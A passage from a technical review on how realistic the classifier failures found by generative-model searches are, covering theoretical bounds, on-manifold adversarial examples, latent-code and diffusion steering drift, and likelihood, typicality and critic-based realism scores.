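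### An argument from the number of inputs and outputs

Song and colleagues did optimise, but their paper gives two theoretical arguments for why the results should still be legitimate. One assumes an ideal generator, which always produces a legitimate image of the requested class, so u is zero and every error is the target's. Suppose the target's score for an image is roughly a linear function of the latent code, with weights of size one. If each of the code's m numbers moves by a small amount ε in the worst direction, the score changes by about ε·m. When m is large, these small changes add up to a wrong answer.

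Appendix A of their paper drops the ideal generator and asks which of the two networks is more likely to be at fault. It starts from a proposition about a linear function that turns m inputs into n outputs by multiplying them by a matrix W. The entries of W are random, mutually independent and no larger than K in size. If each input changes by at most ε, then with probability 1 − δ the average change per output is at most

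4εK · √(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ))/n) + εKm.

The bound grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of outputs. A generator has few inputs (the code) and many outputs (the pixels), while a classifier has many inputs and few outputs. On the standard handwritten digit dataset, for example, the classifier reduces 784 pixels to ten scores. Song and colleagues infer that a small change to the code should disturb the classifier more than the generator. So when the classifier's answer stops matching the intended label, the classifier is probably wrong.

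Real generators and classifiers aren't linear, so in the appendix Song and colleagues replace each with its best linear approximation near a given input and assume that the entries of the resulting matrix are independent and bounded. They call their assumptions strong and say they haven't rigorously proved the relationship for non-linear functions.

The independence assumption is hard to accept for an image generator. If a small change to the code changed neighbouring pixels independently, the result would look like static. For a stroke to get thicker, for example, neighbouring pixels have to change together.

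The proposition is also weaker than it seems. If no entry of W exceeds K and no input moves by more than ε, then no output can move by more than εKm, whether or not the entries are random. This limit is already the second term of the bound. The first term, the only one containing n, just makes the bound looser, so the proposition gives no reason to think that having more outputs makes a function more stable. It does imply that functions with fewer inputs have a smaller worst case, provided that K is the same for both networks. But K may differ, and a smaller upper limit on the change doesn't guarantee a smaller change.

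Finally, a small average change per pixel can still alter the label, as with the digit 1. The human ratings of 86.6% and 88.8% support the appendix's conclusion for digits but not its reasoning. I would treat the argument as a reason to run the human test, which Song and colleagues did.

### Errors on data with a known distribution

The second premise is that the target sometimes fails on realistic inputs. Almost every classifier gets some real test inputs wrong, but researchers dispute whether the errors that a search finds are realistic. Many have held that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, where the target had no training data. If all adversarial examples did, a search over a perfect generator's outputs would find few errors.

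Testing this requires data whose manifold is known exactly. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), later retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, constructs such a dataset. The data are points on two spheres with the same centre, with radii 1 and 1.3, in 500-dimensional space. The task is to say which sphere a point belongs to. Every point on either sphere is equally likely, so any such point is realistic by construction, and its correct label is always known.

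They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then started from random points and moved them in small steps towards a higher loss, putting each point back on its sphere after every step. This search found errors, all exactly on the data manifold. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

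A target can therefore make no errors on 20 million test points and still have realistic errors close to a typical input. The experiment also shows that when errors are this rare, the sampling argument requires a generator that almost never produces artefacts. Suppose e is one in ten million and h is 50%. Even if only one in a million of the generator's samples were an artefact, about five in six of the failures would be artefacts.

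A simpler network in the same paper shows where such errors can come from. Its boundary between the two classes is an ellipsoid, the set of points where Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, with one coefficient αᵢ for each of the 500 dimensions. The network is perfect if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. It learned a perfect boundary with unlimited training data, but with a million training points, most of the coefficients ended up outside this range. Gilmer and colleagues give 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ in the text, but 394 and 10⁻¹¹ in a figure caption. A typical point has a small component in every dimension, so the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out, except at rare points that a search can find.

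Errors as rare as 10⁻²⁰ still count as realistic, but they matter only if someone can choose the input.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that on this dataset any model with a given error rate must have errors near most points, however it was trained. If p is the accuracy on the inner sphere and n is the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. The distance is small because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Even if all the errors are in a single cap around a pole, a cap containing 1% of the sphere extends nearly to the equator, and so is close to most of the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the measured distances were close to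 this limit. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a similar result for points on a sphere, whatever the shape of the class boundary.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to real data. Gilmer and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits by constructing a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from it. An actual network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so the geometry of the digits allows errors much farther away than the network's were. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) similarly argues that a robust classifier can exist when each class occupies a small, concentrated region.

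Even on the two spheres, the errors aren't inevitable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies almost all inputs there correctly, including adversarial ones. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are nearly always about r√2 apart, which is 1.41 for the inner sphere and 1.84 for the outer one. Linking every pair of points within a distance slightly above 1.41 therefore joins the inner points into one tight cluster and leaves the outer points isolated. The errors that Gilmer and colleagues found were thus a property of their trained networks, and the second premise has to be checked for each target.

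### Errors on known and learned manifolds of images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele ran this check on images in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018). They built a dataset, FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with each image randomly shifted, sheared, resized and rotated. A fixed program makes each image from the letter, typeface and transformation settings, so the manifold is the set of all images the program can produce.

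They also used handwritten characters (EMNIST), small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and celebrity faces (CelebA), for which nobody has such a program. For these they trained a separate generator for each class, using a VAE-GAN. This combines a GAN's discriminator with an encoder that turns an image into a latent code and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. The targets were ordinary image classifiers, five for each training set size, which ranged from 250 to 40,000 images.

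They first ran a standard perturbation attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each successful FONTS attack, they looked for the nearest image that the program could have made. This was almost always the original test image, so the perturbation had moved the image away from the manifold at nearly a right angle. The results were similar for handwriting, where they approximated the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

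Stutz and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss. A well-trained classifier has a loss near zero almost everywhere on the manifold, so moving along the manifold changes the loss very little, and the loss rises fastest in a direction that leads off the manifold. They assume that the loss is constant near the starting image, which can't be exactly true if there are errors nearby, but their argument does explain why an unconstrained search leaves the manifold.

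They then searched the code instead, changing the transformation settings for FONTS and, for the other datasets, changing the latent code and decoding the result. This search also found errors, though they were significantly harder to obtain. On FONTS, the errors looked like ordinary variations of the letter. With the learned generators, the changes included removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

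The success rate depended heavily on the kind of attack. In the handwriting plots in Stutz, Hein and Schiele's *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, one attack on the learned manifold succeeded at most about 3% of the time, and another succeeded roughly half the time or more.

The off-manifold view therefore holds for ordinary perturbation attacks but not for all adversarial inputs. The effect of more training data is more useful for the sampling argument. As the targets' test error fell, the on-manifold search succeeded less often. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake that shows up on a test set. Perturbation attacks succeeded about as often as before, except against networks trained to resist them. Better training thus lowered e but did little for off-manifold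 inputs. A generator's artefacts aren't worst-case perturbations, so these results can't be used to estimate h, but they give no reason to expect h to fall along with e.

FONTS provides the clearest evidence, but its labels need some care because the transformations include rotations of up to 90 degrees, and an H on its side looks very much like an I with serifs. For the other datasets, the second premise depends on the first, because the errors count as realistic only if the VAE-GANs are good enough. Stutz and colleagues did not have people judge the images, and they say that most of the faces were not very realistic.

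They tested this indirectly by training classifiers on the on-manifold errors. If those images resemble real ones, accuracy on real test images should improve. With FONTS it improved considerably, especially when training images were scarce. The benefit was smaller for handwriting and disappeared for clothes, as one would expect if the learned manifolds were getting worse. The benefit came back when they replaced the VAE-GAN with simple transformations such as shifts and rotations.

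### Why some generator errors are unavoidable

The first premise requires u to be small, but for some kinds of content it can't be zero, for a mathematical reason. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a study of plausible falsehoods stated by language models, shows that producing only valid text is at least as hard as recognising whether text is valid.

Divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training data, with distribution P, contain no errors. Let p be the model's distribution, and let err be the probability that it produces an error. Now use the model as a classifier that calls a string valid if p gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Test this classifier on a mixture, half drawn from P and half picked at random from E, and call its error rate err_iiv, for "is it valid". Then

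err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the probabilities that P and p give to the strings classified as valid.

Let a be the share of errors that the classifier accepts and b the share of real strings that it rejects, so that 2 · err_iiv = a + b. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces accepted errors at least a of the time. It produces rejected strings at least b − δ of the time. At most |V|/|E| of this can come from valid strings, because there are |V| of them and each rejected one has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest must come from rejected errors, and adding this to the share from accepted errors gives the bound.

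The bound is informative when there are many more ways to be wrong than right and δ is small. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, since it requires the model's probabilities to match the data in one respect. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ weren't small, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the standard training loss, so training tends to reduce δ.

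There is a more concrete bound for facts that follow no pattern. It uses the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. This rate estimates how often the next fact will be one the model has never seen, and the model can only guess such a fact or say that it doesn't know. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. The full bound subtracts 2/364, δ and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the singleton rate, where N is the number of training examples. With δ = 0, the lower limit is about 19% for a billion examples but only about 8% for a million.

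The idea goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the 2023 bound is uninformative once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible statements missing from it, and that a second version avoids this problem only by adding an assumption.

A model can avoid errors by repeating its training data or always answering "I don't know", but neither helps to find new test inputs. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work on a trade-off between validity and breadth, which found that for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or miss part of the valid range. A generator that avoids invalid text by missing part of that range may leave out the very inputs on which the target fails, in which case u and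 e would both fall.

It would be a mistake to read the birthday figure as a general floor for u. The theorem concerns strings that never occur in the data, and real people do get birthdays wrong. A generated message from a user with a wrong date in it may be perfectly realistic. Language models also rarely make spelling mistakes, because spelling has patterns that they can learn. By the same logic, a good image generator can presumably learn textures and lighting with very few errors. The reason for expecting a small δ also depends on a particular training loss. GANs don't use it, and chatbots get further training that can undo the calibration, so the lower bound may not hold for them. (It doesn't follow that they make fewer errors.)

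The floor matters where realism depends on arbitrary facts. Suppose a generator produces photographs of cars, and 20% of them show a number plate that belongs to a different model of car. Nothing else in the picture reveals the mismatch. If the target is a pedestrian detector with an error rate of 5%, the plates shouldn't affect it, so h equals e and 80% of the failures have matching plates, the same share as in all samples. If instead the target compares each plate with a vehicle register and the tester has labelled every picture "match", the target will correctly report every mismatch, but each report will count as an error, so h is 100%. With the same generator and the same 5% error rate on realistic pictures, only about 17% of the failures would be realistic.

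## How the search can lead away from realistic data

The estimates in the previous section assume that every failure is a random draw from the generator. But most of the searches described earlier adjust a latent code or steer the denoising steps until the target fails, which can lead to outputs that the generator would almost never produce without steering.

### How far a small shift goes

A generator's code might consist of 128 numbers, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The length of a code is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Each square averages 1, so the length is usually close to √128, or about 11.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

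Suppose the search shifts each of the code's 128 numbers by 0.5, up or down, whichever raises the target's error more. The shift has a length of 0.5 × √128, or about 5.7. On average it is at right angles to the original code, so the squared lengths add up to 128 + 32 = 160. The new length is about 12.6, which is less than two standard deviations above the usual length. A check that rejected codes more than two standard deviations from the usual length would accept roughly half of the shifted codes.

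But an ordinary code's position along any fixed direction also follows a standard Gaussian, and the shift moves the code 5.7 standard deviations along one direction. A random draw lands that far out about once in 130 million attempts. The search can also shrink the shifted code back to a length of exactly 11.3, which leaves it about 5 standard deviations out but undetectable by any check on length.

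| | Ordinary code | Shifted code | Shifted, then shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical length | 11.3 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Average position along the direction of the shift | 0 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Share of the numbers between −2 and 2 | 95% | 93% | 96% |

Random sampling explores a much smaller range of codes than gradient-based optimisation. Among 100 random codes, the one furthest along a given direction lies about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, and among a million, about 4.9. An optimiser with access to the target's gradients can go further in a few steps.

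These figures are informative only if the direction is fixed in advance, because every code of length 11.3 is 11.3 standard deviations out along its own direction, which is not unusual. If the target's score is a linear function of the code, the worst direction is the same for every code, and the figure of 5.7 is exact. In a real network the worst direction changes from code to code, so 5.7 is only a rough guide.

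Training corrects the generator only on the codes it samples, and very few of those are rare, so there is little reason to rely on a rare code to give a realistic image. It may still do so if the generator generalizes beyond the codes it saw in training.

Artefacts make this worse because the target often fails on them too. When a search only samples, a faulty region that contains a millionth of the codes affects about a millionth of the samples. The region's size matters much less for an optimiser, which can reach the same region from many starting points if the target's error rises on the way there.

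### Ordinary codes, foreign images

Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, tested how far a trained GAN's output can stray from its training data. They chose images unlike the training data and searched for input codes that would make the GAN reproduce them. One generator was trained only on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its 128 target images were handwritten characters, celebrity faces, shoes, and photographs of objects from other categories.

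The search minimised the difference between the generated image and the chosen one, plus a penalty on the code. The penalty compared the averages of the code's numbers and of their squares, cubes and fourth powers with the values expected of a standard Gaussian. The researchers then ran the Anderson–Darling test, which checks whether a list of numbers could have come from a given distribution and gives extra weight to extreme values.

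Between 99% and 100% of the codes passed. With codes of 512 numbers, the typical error per pixel was about 6% of the brightness range, and the results looked close to the chosen images. Codes of 100 numbers gave an error of about 10%. Even with conditional GANs, where the class label was fixed in advance, Pasquini and colleagues still found a code for every image under every label.

These codes were, if anything, too ordinary. The test was set to reject 5% of genuine codes, so about six out of 128 genuine codes should have failed. The test also ignores the order of the numbers in a code. Shuffling them doesn't change the test result, but it makes the generator produce a different image. A test of this kind therefore can't detect a shift in a particular direction, which is the kind of shift a search makes.

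The penalty raised the mean squared pixel error of the Gaussian-code generators by about 20% to 80%, depending on the training data and the length of the code.

The attack failed on a GAN trained on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, probably because those images vary so little. GANs built on a different network design, ResNet, also resisted it, even when trained on varied photographs. The experiment shows that codes can pass a standard statistical test and still produce a foreign image. It doesn't show how often an ordinary search for a target model's errors would end up with one, because this search was aimed at particular foreign images, and the images were only 32 by 32 pixels.

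### Gaps between clusters

Some artefacts appear even when nobody steers the generator. Real data often fall into separate clusters. For example, handwritten 0s and 6s are both common, but a shape halfway between them is rare and has no clear label. A typical GAN is continuous, meaning that a small enough change to the code changes the image only slightly. Any two Gaussian codes are also connected by a path of possible codes. If one code gives a 0 and another a 6, the codes on the path between them must give shapes that change gradually from 0 to 6, and some of those shapes belong to neither cluster.

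Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, calculated how many samples must fall into such a gap. Suppose the data form two equally common clusters at a distance D from each other, and changing the code by one unit moves the image by at most L. The codes for one cluster must then be at least D/L away from the codes for the other. The region between them holds the least probability when its two edges are flat and parallel. If the generator covers both clusters equally and α is the share of its samples that land on a cluster, then

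α + (D / (L√(2π))) · exp(−½ · Φ⁻¹(α/2)²) ≤ 1,

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. When α is close to 1, the exponential is also close to 1, so at least about 0.4 × D/L of the samples fall into the gap.

If D/L is 0.1, 4% of all samples fall in the gap between the clusters. In the previous section's table, the artefact rate could be at most 0.22% for a target with an error rate of 1%. To keep the samples in the gap alone below that limit, L has to be at least 180 times D, so a change of less than a hundredth of a unit in the code would have to move the image all the way from one cluster to the other.

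More clusters mean more boundaries. Tanielian and colleagues prove that the highest possible α falls towards zero as the number of clusters grows, if L and the distances between clusters stay the same and the generator keeps covering the clusters. In a two-dimensional experiment with 25 clusters placed far apart, it was close to zero. A generator can avoid the gaps between clusters by leaving out some clusters. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes this trade-off and uses it to explain why GANs sometimes drop part of their training data.

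Gaps affect a search more than their share of the samples suggests. A search that moves the code from a clear 0 towards something the target classifies as a 6 has to cross the gap, and the target's answer changes somewhere along the way. If the search stops at the first wrong answer, it may well stop inside the gap, at a shape that people can't label either. Conditional generators reduce this problem because the label is a separate input, but gaps can remain within a class that consists of several clusters. Tanielian and colleagues give the example of soap bubbles, which appear in photographs of many different scenes.

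Their remedy uses the fact that a well-trained generator has to change the image very quickly in the gap to keep the gap small. They add small random changes to each code, measure the average change in the image, and reject the samples that change most. This needs no retraining and works for any generator that turns codes into images.

They measured precision, the share of generated images that fall close to real ones, and recall, the share of real images that fall close to generated ones.

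| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, all samples | 91.2% | 93.7% |
| Digits, steepest 20% rejected | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| Clothes, all samples | 86.3% | 88.2% |
| Clothes, steepest 20% rejected | 89.8% | 84.9% |

The gain is smaller than it looks. For digits, 8.8% of the original samples were off the data. After rejection, 6.7% of the remaining four-fifths were, which is 5.4% of the original number. Rejecting 20 of every 100 samples therefore removed only three or four bad ones, and about five in six of the rejected samples were fine. Recall also fell, which shows that some of the rejected images resembled real images that the remaining ones no longer covered. The method did better on an artificial dataset with nine clusters, where keeping the least steep 70% of samples gave almost perfect precision.

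These experiments had no target model, so they didn't measure what share of realistic failures rejection would discard. That share could be higher than five in six or much lower. The steepest samples included shapes between a 0 and a 6, which a digit classifier is also likely to get wrong, but unusual real handwriting may fall in the same region.

### Drift during diffusion steering

A diffusion model can correct some of the damage from steering because it keeps denoising after each push. But the correction is weakest at the start, when the image is almost pure noise and the direction of the push is least reliable.

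Many attacks calculate the push from an estimate of the clean image, as described earlier. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, point out that the quality of this estimate depends on what the diffusion model has learned to predict. Let the noisy image be z = t·x + (1 − t)·n, where x is the clean image, n is the noise, and t rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. If the model predicts n, the estimate of the clean image is

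x̂ = (z − (1 − t) · predicted noise) / t,

and any error in the predicted noise gets multiplied by (1 − t)/t. At t = 0.05 the multiplier is 19, and it grows without limit as t approaches 0. If the model predicts x − n instead, the multiplier is 1 − t, which never exceeds 1. If it predicts x directly, there is nothing to convert.

The multiplier alone doesn't determine the final error, because the errors being multiplied may also differ in size. For example, noise is easy to predict when the image is almost all noise. Lee and Lee therefore trained small networks that differed only in what they predicted. The data lay near two crossed lines in a space of up to 512 dimensions. They steered the samples strongly, then counted a sample as on the data if its distance from the lines was within the range that covers the closest 95% of real points. In 512 dimensions, 93.3% of the samples met this standard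 when the network predicted clean data, compared with 21.5% when it predicted x − n and 0.5% when it predicted noise.

They also steered large image models towards 143 bird species, using one classifier to steer and another to check the species. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is lower when the two match more closely. When the checking classifier recognised the intended species in about 26.6% of images, the FID against real photographs of the same species was 32.9 for a model that predicts clean images and 38.1 for one that predicts noise.

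Stronger steering raised the noise-predicting model's success to 29.6%, but many of its birds now had similar poses and dark backgrounds. Its FID against ImageNet as a whole rose from 6.7 to 14.2. Someone using only the checking classifier would have seen an improvement. Lee and Lee reviewed 17 papers on this kind of steering, and only two measured whether samples still resembled real data.

These image models also differed in design and size, as Lee and Lee acknowledge, so the bird results are weaker evidence about the prediction target than the crossed lines. The steering was also towards a correct species rather than an error, but the mechanism should be the same because both kinds of steering follow a classifier's gradient.

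Even the pull towards the correct label can cause drift. Huang and Tang create this pull with the exaggeration step described earlier, which is called classifier-free guidance. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) explains that this guidance pushes samples away from the data the model has learned and can produce distorted or oversaturated images. The paper proposes a correction to the sampling rule, and *Manifold-Optimal Guidance* (2026) proposes another, which chooses the direction and strength of each push together. Both papers study guidance in general, so their results may not apply to searches for errors.

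### Hidden perturbations

An image can drift away from realistic data and still look fine. *NatADiff* warns of such hidden perturbations. They probably arise because regions where an ordinary classifier is wrong often lie imperceptibly close to natural images, and steering tends to end in the nearest such region. The classifier's error then has little to do with what the image shows.

The paper makes three changes to the sampling process, besides aiming for the boundary between the two classes:

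- The gradient comes from the target's average output over several transformed copies of the image. Cropping, rotating or shifting an image often destroys a small perturbation, so the remaining gradient should favour visible features.
- Steering starts only after the noisiest part of the process.
- At some steps the method adds noise back and denoises again, several times over, so that the diffusion model gets more chances to repair the image.

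In a test of the transformed copies, the researchers steered Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, towards randomly chosen wrong answers from one classifier. They then showed the images to nine classifiers, including that one. ImageNet-A is a collection of real photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

| | Without transformed copies | With transformed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the classifier used for steering | 98.7% | 96.9% |
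| Fooled classifiers, average of nine | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| FID against ordinary ImageNet photographs | 56.7 | 66.5 |
| FID against ImageNet-A | 81.7 | 77.3 |

The higher average suggests that fewer of the errors came from perturbations specific to one classifier. But the images moved closer to known difficult photographs and further from ordinary ones, so whether they became more realistic depends on which distribution they are compared with. The FID values also call for caution, because in the paper's main comparison, a set of real photographs scored 58.0 against ordinary ImageNet photographs, worse than some of the generated sets.

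Almost all the measures improved as the researchers aimed more strongly for the class boundary. Raising the strength from 0 to 0.5 increased the average success rate from 52.1% to 69.5% and lowered the FID against ordinary photographs from 67.7 to 61.7. But high strengths sometimes produced images that showed both objects or only the wrong one, so the classifier's supposedly wrong answer was partly or entirely right. FID can't detect this problem because a realistic image of the wrong object can still score well. The researchers chose a strength of 0.2 after inspecting images by hand.

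Artefacts could also inflate the success rate. When the classifier was ViT-H, the largest one tested, and the wrong answer was chosen at random, the images fooled the nine classifiers 73.2% of the time on average, the highest rate in the comparison. They also had by far the worst FID, at 88.0. The researchers attribute both results to visible artefacts. Choosing a wrong answer similar to the right one lowered the average success rate only slightly, to 69.7%, but reduced the FID to 53.9. However, it also made many of the errors less interesting, such as a confusion between two similar breeds of dog.

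### What weaker searches give up

The simplest remedy is to limit the total distance the search may move the code from its starting point. Song and colleagues' digit search limits each number in the code separately, which is much less strict. With a limit of 0.5 per number, the shifted code in the 128-number example would incur no penalty. If the code may move by at most one unit in total, it can gain at most one standard deviation in any direction. The search will then miss failures further from its starting codes, so it has to try more of those codes.

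Truncation keeps codes near the centre of the Gaussian, where a GAN's images tend to be cleaner but more alike. Tanielian and colleagues compared it on BigGAN with their own method, which rejects steep samples. Truncation worked particularly well for simple classes such as parachutes, while rejection could do better for varied ones such as bubbles. Neither protects against an optimiser unless the search applies the same limit, and even then a limit on each number in the code is weak. In the example, 93% of the shifted numbers still lie between −2 and 2, compared with 95% of ordinary ones.

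Another option is to check each result and reject those that look wrong. In the search over editing instructions by Song, Go and Jung, the language model explains each rejection in a sentence, which the search uses to choose its next instructions. This saves attempts, but the search also gradually adapts to what the language model will accept. The limit of 100 queries per photograph leaves little room to exploit the language model's mistakes, but the search also misses failures that take more queries to find.

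For diffusion models, weaker steering can result in surprisingly little loss. *DPAC* compares ordinary steering with the corrected version described earlier. Each row of the table describes 1,300 images made to fool an ordinary ImageNet classifier into giving a chosen wrong answer.

| Steering strength | Ordinary: success | Ordinary: FID | *DPAC*: success | *DPAC*: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 35.35 | 50.1% | 35.74 |
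| 1 | 100% | 34.98 | 97.9% | 34.58 |
| 2 | 100% | 34.66 | 100% | 33.90 |
| 5 | 100% | 39.90 | 99.9% | 35.09 |
| 10 | 100% | 69.37 | 99.6% | 44.89 |

The correction helps most at a strength of 10, where it lowers the FID from 69.37 to 44.89. But ordinary steering already succeeds every time at a strength of 1, so a strength of 10 is unnecessary. At strengths 1 and 2, the correction improves the FID by less than one point, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few images. At a strength of 0.5, it roughly halves the success rate without improving the FID.

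The target classifier had no special defences. A hardened classifier may need much stronger steering, which could make the correction more useful, although the paper also notes that the correction's gains can shrink for stronger classifiers. A low FID also doesn't rule out hidden perturbations. Both versions steer only during the last fifth of the denoising steps, when the picture's content is largely settled, so steering may add a small perturbation more easily than it changes what the picture shows.

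## Realism scores computed from data

A search can return thousands of failures, more than people can easily inspect, so researchers often compute realism scores. Some scores rate a single input, and others rate a whole set. Theis uses coin tosses to explain several faults in these scores, because people know what a genuine series of tosses looks like.

### Likelihood and perplexity

The simplest score is the likelihood P(x), which is the probability (or probability density, for continuous data) of an input x under the data distribution P. An input with a very low P(x) seems unlikely to have come from P. Nobody knows P exactly for photographs or text, so researchers train a generative model and use its probabilities instead.

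A likelihood score can give its best rating to an unrealistic output. Suppose a program simulates 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence, and so the one with the best score, is 100 heads. It is about seven times as probable as any particular sequence with 51 heads and 49 tails. But about 10²⁹ sequences have 51 heads and only one has 100, so anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect a bug.

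Counting the heads would catch the bug, but it would miss a program that strictly alternates between heads and tails. A tester could also check for alternation, but a tester who checked for every possible exact pattern would reject every sequence, because each sequence matches at least the pattern that consists of that sequence itself.

Image models have the same problem. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on one dataset and tested it on another. Glow can calculate the exact likelihood of an image, which they measured in bits per dimension (−log₂ of the likelihood, divided by the number of pixel values). A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

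| Glow trained on | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap in the first row adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore assigned a typical house-number image about 2³³⁰⁰ times the likelihood of a typical image of the kind it was trained on. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders showed the same pattern. Nalisnick and colleagues left out GANs because evaluating a GAN's likelihood is an open problem, so this score isn't readily available for many of the searches described earlier.

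The effect doesn't hold in reverse. Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to images of animals and vehicles than to house numbers. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) notes that the effect is strongest when the training images are more complex than the foreign ones, which suggests that the likelihood partly measures how simple an image is.

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) made diffusion models produce images with unusually high likelihood. The results looked like cartoons or blurred photographs, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring real photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Likelihood also tracked the amount of information in an image, measured by the size of its compressed PNG file, with a correlation of 97%. That figure comes from 192 photographs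 at each of seven levels of blur, from none to extreme, so it probably overstates the correlation among ordinary photographs.

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) reply in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that the problem is using pixels. They calculated the likelihood of features that a pre-trained network extracts from each image, and this detected foreign images about as well as the best existing methods. The choice of description matters because a density depends on how the data are written down. If x follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, values near zero have the highest density, but y = e^(−x) has the same density at every value between 0 and 1. The result is encouraging for detecting a foreign dataset, but a search that can alter an image freely may find an unrealistic one with ordinary features.

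For text, the usual form of likelihood is perplexity. If p is a language model's probability for the next token (a word or piece of a word), the perplexity of a text of N tokens w₁ to w_N is

2^(−(1/N) · Σ log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token, just as bits per dimension is the average per pixel value. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Low perplexity therefore has the same weakness as high likelihood. If a message repeats "ha" 200 times, a good language model soon predicts each new "ha" with near certainty, and the perplexity falls close to 1. A real message with a typing error and an unusual surname has a much higher perplexity.

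### Typicality

If genuine sequences rarely have the highest probability, one could ask for about the right probability instead. The entropy H of a coin is the average of −log₂ P for a single toss, which is exactly 1 bit for a fair coin. For N independent tosses, the typical set contains every sequence x that satisfies

|−(1/N) · log₂ P(x) − H| < δ,

where δ is a small tolerance. As N grows, the probability that a genuine sequence falls in this set approaches 1, however small δ is.

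This fixes the problem with the 51% coin. A sequence of 100 heads has 49 more heads than expected, which is 9.8 standard deviations, and its log-probability is also 9.8 standard deviations from its expected value.

But the typical set test fails completely for a fair coin. Every sequence of N fair tosses has probability 2^(−N), so −(1/N) · log₂ P(x) is exactly 1, which equals the entropy H. The typical set therefore contains every sequence, including 100 heads in a row.

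For an image of pure Gaussian noise, a typicality test checks little more than the Euclidean length of the vector of pixel values, like the length check on latent codes in the previous section, so an optimiser can pass it by adjusting the contrast. Even when the typical set is a small fraction of all sequences, most of its members may be unrealistic. Theis points out that widening the tolerance so that Nδ grows by 1 can double the number of sequences in the set, although the original set may already have contained nearly every sequence a person would ever see.

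*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applies the idea to small batches of images. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the test could not reliably reject photographs of animals and vehicles without also rejecting new photographs of faces. The animal and vehicle batches were even closer to the expected value than the face batches. The test worked better on these datasets with PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, so the result depends on the model as well as the data.

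Theis concludes that typicality is necessary but not sufficient for realism. Typicality and likelihood both describe what x would be like if it came from P, but the tester wants to know whether x came from P. Answering that requires comparing P with other ways x could have arisen.

### Critics and two-sample tests

A classifier trained to separate real inputs from generated ones makes this comparison. Let q be the distribution of the steered samples, and suppose that half the test inputs come from q and half from P. If the classifier answers "generated" for every input in some region A, its accuracy is

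½ · q(A) + ½ · (1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½ · (q(A) − P(A)).

The total variation distance between q and P is the largest value of q(A) − P(A) over all regions A. A classifier with accuracy a therefore shows that the distance is at least 2a − 1. At 80% accuracy, for example, it is at least 0.6. Low accuracy does not show that the distance is small. As *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) notes, a classifier may do no better than guessing because the generator is faithful or because the classifier has failed to learn.

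A critic can also return a number T(x) instead of a yes or no. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier, any such critic gives the bound

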